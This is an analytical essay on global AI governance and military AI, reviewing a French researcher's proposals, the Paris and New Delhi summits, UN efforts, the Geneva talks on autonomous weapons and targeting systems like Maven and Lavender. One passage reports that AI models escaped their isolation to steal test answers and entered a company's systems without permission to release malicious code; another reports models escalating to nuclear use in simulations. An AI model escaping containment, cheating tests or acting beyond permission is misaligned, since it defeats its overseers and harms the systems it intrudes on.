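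Beyond coordination, she wants states to make binding commitments, with ways to verify compliance and sanctions for states that don't comply. They should also write the international rules into national law. She says a government that promotes world standards but passes none at home is at best naive and at worst trying to slow its competitors. The new supervisors should also be able to enforce existing laws on competition, discrimination and intellectual property.

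The rules must also be easy to update, because governments often use a technology long before they agree on how to regulate it. They can reinterpret old law, amend it or write new law, but AI may develop faster than they can do any of these. She points to a clause in the AI Act that lets the European Commission update parts of the law by itself. That works inside the EU because member states have given the Commission such powers, which no world body has.

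Her objection to agencies without treaties partly applies to her own proposed conductor. It could compare texts, find contradictions and suggest who should do what without a treaty, but to assign responsibilities it would need authority over the other bodies, and she doesn't say who would grant it. The G7 is unlikely to take instructions from a coordinator. The conductor wouldn't end forum shopping either, because knowing more about the venues wouldn't change the self-interest behind it. Verification and sanctions, the strongest parts of her plan, require a treaty as much as an AI agency does.

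She hopes for a treaty that the English edition from Ifri (2025) calls an "AI Paris Agreement". This is a strange model for someone who wants sanctions. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate obliges countries to submit plans and report on them, but each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. These lenient terms are partly why almost every country joined, but even so the United States has left twice.

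Her other models have similar problems. She cites the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Criminal Court (ICC) as institutions that make states respect common rules. But the WTO's appeal court stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it, and the United States, China, Russia and India have never joined the ICC. The United States, China and Russia also stayed out of the treaties banning mines and cluster munitions.

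However, universal rules can be effective. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade those chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. A two-thirds majority can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member. This is the kind of flexible rule she wants.

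An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's trade rule, for instance by reserving advanced chips for countries that accept inspections. This would be harder for AI, because the ozone treaty covered a few products that industry could replace. The United States and the main chip-making countries would also have to agree first, so the treaty would probably start as a deal among a few powerful states. De Roucy-Rochegonde wants all countries to have a say from the beginning, but she may have to choose between that and enforcement.

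### What happened in Paris

In her study, she called the AI Action Summit an unprecedented opportunity to agree on a shared vision. She thought it could give momentum to a treaty, though she didn't predict one within the two days. The French government's plans were more modest. On 4 February 2025, Rojas (2025) reported in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* that no binding mechanism was on the agenda for now. De Roucy-Rochegonde told Rojas that many big principles for trustworthy AI were emerging, but that engineers would not find them clear or easy to apply.

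France also shifted the focus from safety, the subject of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, to opportunity and the adoption of AI, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains. Governance was one of five themes, alongside the public interest, work, innovation and culture, and trust.

About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China, India and Germany. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). They also called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against market concentration, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. (Agence Europe attributes these calls to around a hundred countries, which is closer to the number that attended.) The official text, on the website of the Prime Minister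 of Canada, links AI to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. The statement is non-binding. It covers only civilian uses, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). A separate declaration dealt with human control of weapons.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. In an RFI interview that Ifri dates to 14 February, de Roucy-Rochegonde said she had expected the American refusal, because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among the Trump administration's priorities and technology bosses were pushing it to oppose regulation and Europe. Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European rules at the summit.

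The British refusal surprised her more, since she thought the Bletchley declaration had gone in roughly the same direction. But the two texts were less alike than she thought. At Bletchley, governments had concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* criticizes them for making no substantial commitments on safety in Paris, even though the International AI Safety Report was ready. The British government said the Paris text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. The first reason is close to de Roucy-Rochegonde's own criticism of vague declarations.

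She called the two refusals "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", as Coffey reports, because the French presidency had wanted an alliance of democracies behind a text on human rights. She also saw them as typical of the trouble multilateralism was in. China signed, but two of France's closest allies did not. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Meyer (2025) thought China had signed with the aim of gaining a leading role in AI governance. This fits de Roucy-Rochegonde's expectation that China would gain influence as the United States withdrew.

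The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, was much happier with the summit. In March she told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that it had been an immense success and that France still hoped to win Britain over. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the session, conceded that the refusals had somewhat weakened the result (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

According to the same record, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The European Commission announced €200 billion for Europe, of which €50 billion was public money, including €20 billion for giant computing centres. Current AI, a new foundation that supports open models and projects in the public interest, started with €400 million. France also launched a coalition with the UN and the EU to reduce AI's environmental footprint, partly by encouraging smaller models.

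Nearly all of this money was for building AI, not governing or sharing it. Before the summit France had hoped to raise €2.5 billion for the foundation over five years, so it began with €400 million, 16% of its target. De Roucy-Rochegonde reported, from an interview with an adviser to Macron, that the fund was also meant to stop China from monopolising support for AI development in poorer countries, but €400 million is not much for that purpose.

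### From New Delhi to Manchester

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*, Chappaz described it as a direct continuation of Paris. She saw a struggle between the few states and companies that control AI and the rest of the world, and said the question in New Delhi was who would write the rules. A country of the South was at last the sole host, but that didn't give the summit any power over companies.

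UN member states had agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. De Roucy-Rochegonde thought this could be a first step toward the larger structure she wanted. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's forty experts would assess the evidence without prescribing policy, and governments would meet for the dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel resembles the "IPCC of AI" whose limits she had described, and neither body can inspect a company or punish a state.

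The Security Council took up AI again on 23 September 2026, after AI accidents that summer. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the account of Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who called the meeting while France held the Council's presidency. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had got past the barriers separating them from the internet to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Versions of Anthropic's Claude, which should not have had internet access either, had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Altman attended the meeting in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined remotely.

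Barrot called the meeting the first step in an effort at international regulation that would take time but was irreversible. That is optimistic, given how quickly Trump reversed Biden's order on AI. But the Security Council, unlike the other forums, can bind every UN member without a new treaty. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI would address de Roucy-Rochegonde's worry about malicious groups without the treaty she argues has to come first, though the United States and China can each veto it.

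Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham now plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would bring it closer than the Paris statement to what de Roucy-Rochegonde asks for, if governments make them compulsory. The G20 also includes the United States, China, India and the EU, whose agreement matters most. But most of the 119 countries in her count would be represented there only through the African Union or not at all.

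## What have states agreed on military AI, and what does she make of it?

The EU's AI Act and the main statement of the Paris summit both leave out military AI. Governments discuss it mainly along three other tracks, none of which has yet produced a binding rule.

The oldest track is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members ban or restrict particular weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The other two tracks started in The Hague in February 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and the United States presented its own text there, the Political Declaration. France added a smaller text on weapons at the Paris summit in 2025.

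| Effort | Who takes part | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks | 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Could produce a binding protocol, but has not |
| REAIM summits | Governments that choose to attend, with companies and researchers | All military uses of AI | None |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse the American text, without China or Russia | All military uses of AI and autonomy | None |
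| Paris declaration on weapons | 27 states | Human control of weapons that use AI | None |

The difference in subject matters a lot in practice. Suppose a program proposes buildings to bomb and an officer approves each one. Much of the AI that armies use today works this way. The program isn't an autonomous weapon, so a treaty from the CCW talks probably wouldn't cover it, while REAIM and the Political Declaration do.

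### The American declaration

The Political Declaration is a list of good practices. Armed forces should check that new AI systems comply with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses, reduce unintended bias and use methods that auditors can inspect. They should define what each system is for, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also train the people who use it to understand its limits and to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The first version also included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but this was not in the version that other governments endorsed from November 2023.

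Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn it, but has shown little interest in promoting it. In late 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported, although it had voted for similar resolutions under Biden. The declaration looks dormant as a diplomatic project, but it probably survives in the Pentagon's own procedures, since American officials based much of it on rules their armed forces already had.

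### Counting signatures

The REAIM summits appear to be losing support. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

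These numbers aren't strictly comparable because governments signed a different text each time, and the later texts were more demanding. The Hague text was mostly an invitation to states to think about the subject and draw up national policies, while the Spanish one was more specific about chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Some of the fall from 61 to 35 may therefore reflect the change in text. The guest lists also changed from summit to summit, and a count from the closing day may be too low because governments can endorse such texts later.

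Which states agreed is more informative than how many did. China agreed to the vaguest text and to neither of its successors. The United States agreed to two, then stopped after a change of president. Outside the summits, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also a political statement, but it came from the two governments whose behaviour matters most.

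The Paris declaration of February 2025 is narrower. Its signatories promise not to let weapons that operate completely outside human control and a chain of command make life-and-death decisions. According to *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the declaration has 27 signatories and isn't binding. The word "completely" leaves a lot of room, because a commander who launches a drone and tells it to attack any vehicle in a certain area has exercised some control, even if nobody sees the vehicle before the drone hits it.

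### Geneva, November 2026

Of the three tracks, only the CCW talks include all the main military powers and could lead to a binding treaty. They work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2026 an expert group finished three years of work by agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons and some basic principles, as Dorian Burkhalter reported for Swissinfo. The member states then held a conference from 16 November to decide what to do with the result. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial not known to be by de Roucy-Rochegonde, called the conference a moment of truth for the convention.

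The talks began with Russia objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union, so delegates could not adopt an agenda and had to carry on informally. Guterres urged delegates to open negotiations, but Russia and the United States were among those opposed, according to Blick's *L'ONU appelle à agir contre les robots tueurs* (2026). On the last night, delegates crowded around their Russian colleague during a break that was meant to be short, and fifteen of them later whispered together in a stairwell.

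Early on Saturday 21 November, states agreed to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) quotes the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries, which he did not name, had refused the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". Most states wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and some other states with the technology opposed one. The decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding, and Loupia (2026), in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, points out that the rules could remain optional even if the text is ready by 2028.

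States have now agreed to write an instrument, whereas the experts' old task was to formulate "elements" of one. They have also said they need to settle which autonomous weapons the law of war already rules out and which ones states may keep under restrictions. This makes the mandate a little better than Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, suggested when it called the mandate watered down. But the states that objected to the word "negotiate" will have the same power to block the text in 2028.

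### When human control becomes a formality

De Roucy-Rochegonde has said little about REAIM or the Political Declaration. Neither her 2025 study nor her September 2026 article discusses them, and the article doesn't mention the Geneva talks. Her 2024 book, *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, examines the effects of autonomous weapons and whether they are compatible with the law of war. Readers therefore have to infer her views on the diplomacy mostly from what she says about the weapons and AI governance in general.

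She does not oppose military autonomy as such. In 2022 she wrote a study for a research programme that serves the headquarters of the French armed forces. The English summary, Ifri's *Deus ex machina* (2022), describes an arms race led by the United States and China, with Russia close behind, and notes that most military powers were developing autonomous systems despite campaigns for a moratorium. In the study, she warned the French forces against expecting miracles from the technology, but also wrote that military need favoured acquiring the building blocks as fast as possible.

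De Roucy-Rochegonde is much more worried in her September 2026 article, where she asks whether AI changes only the character of war, meaning the form it takes in a given period, or also its nature. The distinction comes from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that war always remained a violent contest of wills with a political purpose. She takes the case for continuity seriously. The front in Ukraine resembles the trenches of 1916, weapons have been putting distance between fighters since the bow, and humans still formally decide to strike. But she argues that AI changes the people who fight, and therefore changes the nature of war.

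She describes how people gradually lose control over targeting decisions. AI produces more information and possible targets than people can examine, and commanders expect quicker decisions. Officers know roughly what kinds of data the system uses, but they can't see why it picked a particular target. They assume it has considered more than they could, so they approve its suggestion. In time they lose the skill of judging for themselves, as people who always use satellite navigation may get worse at finding their way. They keep only "residual" control, in practice no more than a veto.

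Her main example is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026. Using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, the attackers hit more than 900 targets in twelve hours. That is one every 48 seconds on average, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams were working at once and may have checked the targets beforehand. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged.

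De Roucy-Rochegonde treats Minab as a sign that people can come to trust the machine instead of checking. It may be, but outdated intelligence led people to bomb the wrong buildings long before AI. We could blame the software only if we knew that it proposed the school as a target and that officers would have looked more carefully without it. Her evidence from Gaza is more direct. Journalists who investigated a program called Lavender reported that Israeli operators using it had only a few dozen seconds to approve a target. That is too little time for anyone to seriously review the case for killing someone.

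She also uses Minab to illustrate what the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls a responsibility gap, when no one can be held fully responsible for a harm. She asks whether the blame lies with the operator, the algorithm, the engineer or whoever supplied the old data, and concludes that the only "agent" that selected the target can't stand trial. Her conclusion goes too far, because the law of war already requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a state is responsible for what its forces do. An officer who approves targets without time to check them has arguably broken that duty, and so have the superiors who set the pace. But governments rarely prosecute such cases, with or without AI.

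Her warning about speed is more convincing. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other and back down over the missiles in Cuba. If both sides let machines detect and respond to attacks, leaders might have minutes or seconds, and the side that stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for a common rule, because neither side can safely slow down alone.

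She cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London to show that the danger isn't purely speculative. He had three leading language models play out 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 20 of the 21 games (95%) involved the tactical use of nuclear weapons. The models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18% of the time. A game in which nobody dies is a weak guide to a real crisis, but the result is still a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, a point Biden and Xi had accepted.

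It is less certain how far autonomy has already gone. She opens the article with two Ukrainian claims. President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that his army had captured a position using only robots and drones. In June a drone maker said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers during a test two years earlier. The second claim would be a milestone if true, but it comes from a manufacturer. Burkhalter reported that, a month before the Geneva experts finished, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons.

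### One negotiation or two?

The technology supports de Roucy-Rochegonde's objection to separate talks on civilian and military AI. For example, a drone can recognise a tank with methods that researchers developed to identify cats in photographs.

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and in March 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court has since upheld the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). De Roucy-Rochegonde says that a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. "Veto" is too strong, since the government could turn to other suppliers and punish the one that refused. But she is right that the case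 was unusual. Governments had failed for years to agree on limits to autonomous weapons, and a company tried to set one through its terms of sale for a civilian product.

But separate talks have advantages. Russia held up the Geneva conference for most of a week, and it could have delayed work on civilian AI too if that had been on the same agenda. There is also already a body of law on whom soldiers may attack, with no equivalent in recruitment or medicine. Merging the talks would probably lose support, since about 60 countries signed the civilian statement at the Paris summit and only 27 signed the one on weapons. It would be more realistic to keep the talks separate and close the gaps between them, for instance by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess military misuse.

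### Use before rules

By the time states agree on rules for a technology, they are often already using it in ways they are reluctant to give up. France, de Roucy-Rochegonde's own country, is an example. It promoted the Paris declaration, and in June 2026 the National Assembly's European affairs committee received *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Pribetich, 2026), a report by one of its members on a resolution in favour of a binding treaty. Meanwhile, the French army's Pendragon project is due to deliver its first robotic combat unit in summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones capable of fully autonomous missions. That is about a year before the Geneva text is due, so French diplomats will be negotiating about a weapon their army already has.

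The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the same lesson from the successful 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. CCW members agreed to the ban before armies had come to rely on these weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. But the lasers had limited military value, while autonomy is very useful in Ukraine. Both sides there jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can complete its attack without the link gets through when others don't.

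Governments can also ban a weapon after armies have become used to it. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments banned its use in 1925 because they had seen what it did and found it less useful than they had hoped. Generals may become more interested in limits on autonomous weapons if these turn out to be unreliable or kill an army's own soldiers, but a ban will get harder to achieve every year if they work well.

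### Voluntary promises or a treaty without the great powers

The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions give de Roucy-Rochegonde some hope. They succeeded despite reluctant states because they persuaded willing governments to write treaties outside the CCW, whose consensus rule had blocked them. Governments could take the same route now. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, sets out the choice between staying with the CCW, moving to another forum inside or outside the UN, and falling back on voluntary pledges. CeSIA counts about 130 countries that have shown support for a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel are not among them.

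A treaty without those three would still bind its members, and it could stop their companies from exporting autonomous weapons or key parts. It could also make the weapons disreputable. The mine treaty did this well enough that the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades without joining. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. They would probably hesitate to give up autonomous drones that Russia could keep.

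Verification would also be harder than for mines, which inspectors can count and destroy, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. Armed groups are a further problem because treaties bind states. De Roucy-Rochegonde says that 469 non-state groups used drones in attacks in 2025, compared with 10 that had access to armed drones in 2010. Humans probably piloted most of these drones, so the figure reflects the spread of drones more than of AI, but the groups could add autonomy later with cheap commercial parts.

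The main advantage of voluntary texts was that the United States took part. It endorsed The Hague and Seoul texts and wrote the Political Declaration, and these at least gave allied armies a common standard for testing and training. Now that Washington has lost interest, voluntary texts also lack the support of the strongest military power, and they still bind nobody. A treaty among willing states therefore looks better than it did in 2024.

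However, it would have to cover systems that recommend targets to a human who approves them. Maven and Lavender, the programs that worry de Roucy-Rochegonde most, work this way, so a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention would probably not affect either. The Political Declaration, which she doesn't discuss, comes closer to her concern because it calls for armies to train people against automation bias and test their systems rigorously. Willing states could bind themselves to those measures and add a minimum standard for checking targets, including a limit on the age of the intelligence. They would lose some speed against an enemy that accepted no such limits, but much less than if they gave up the systems.
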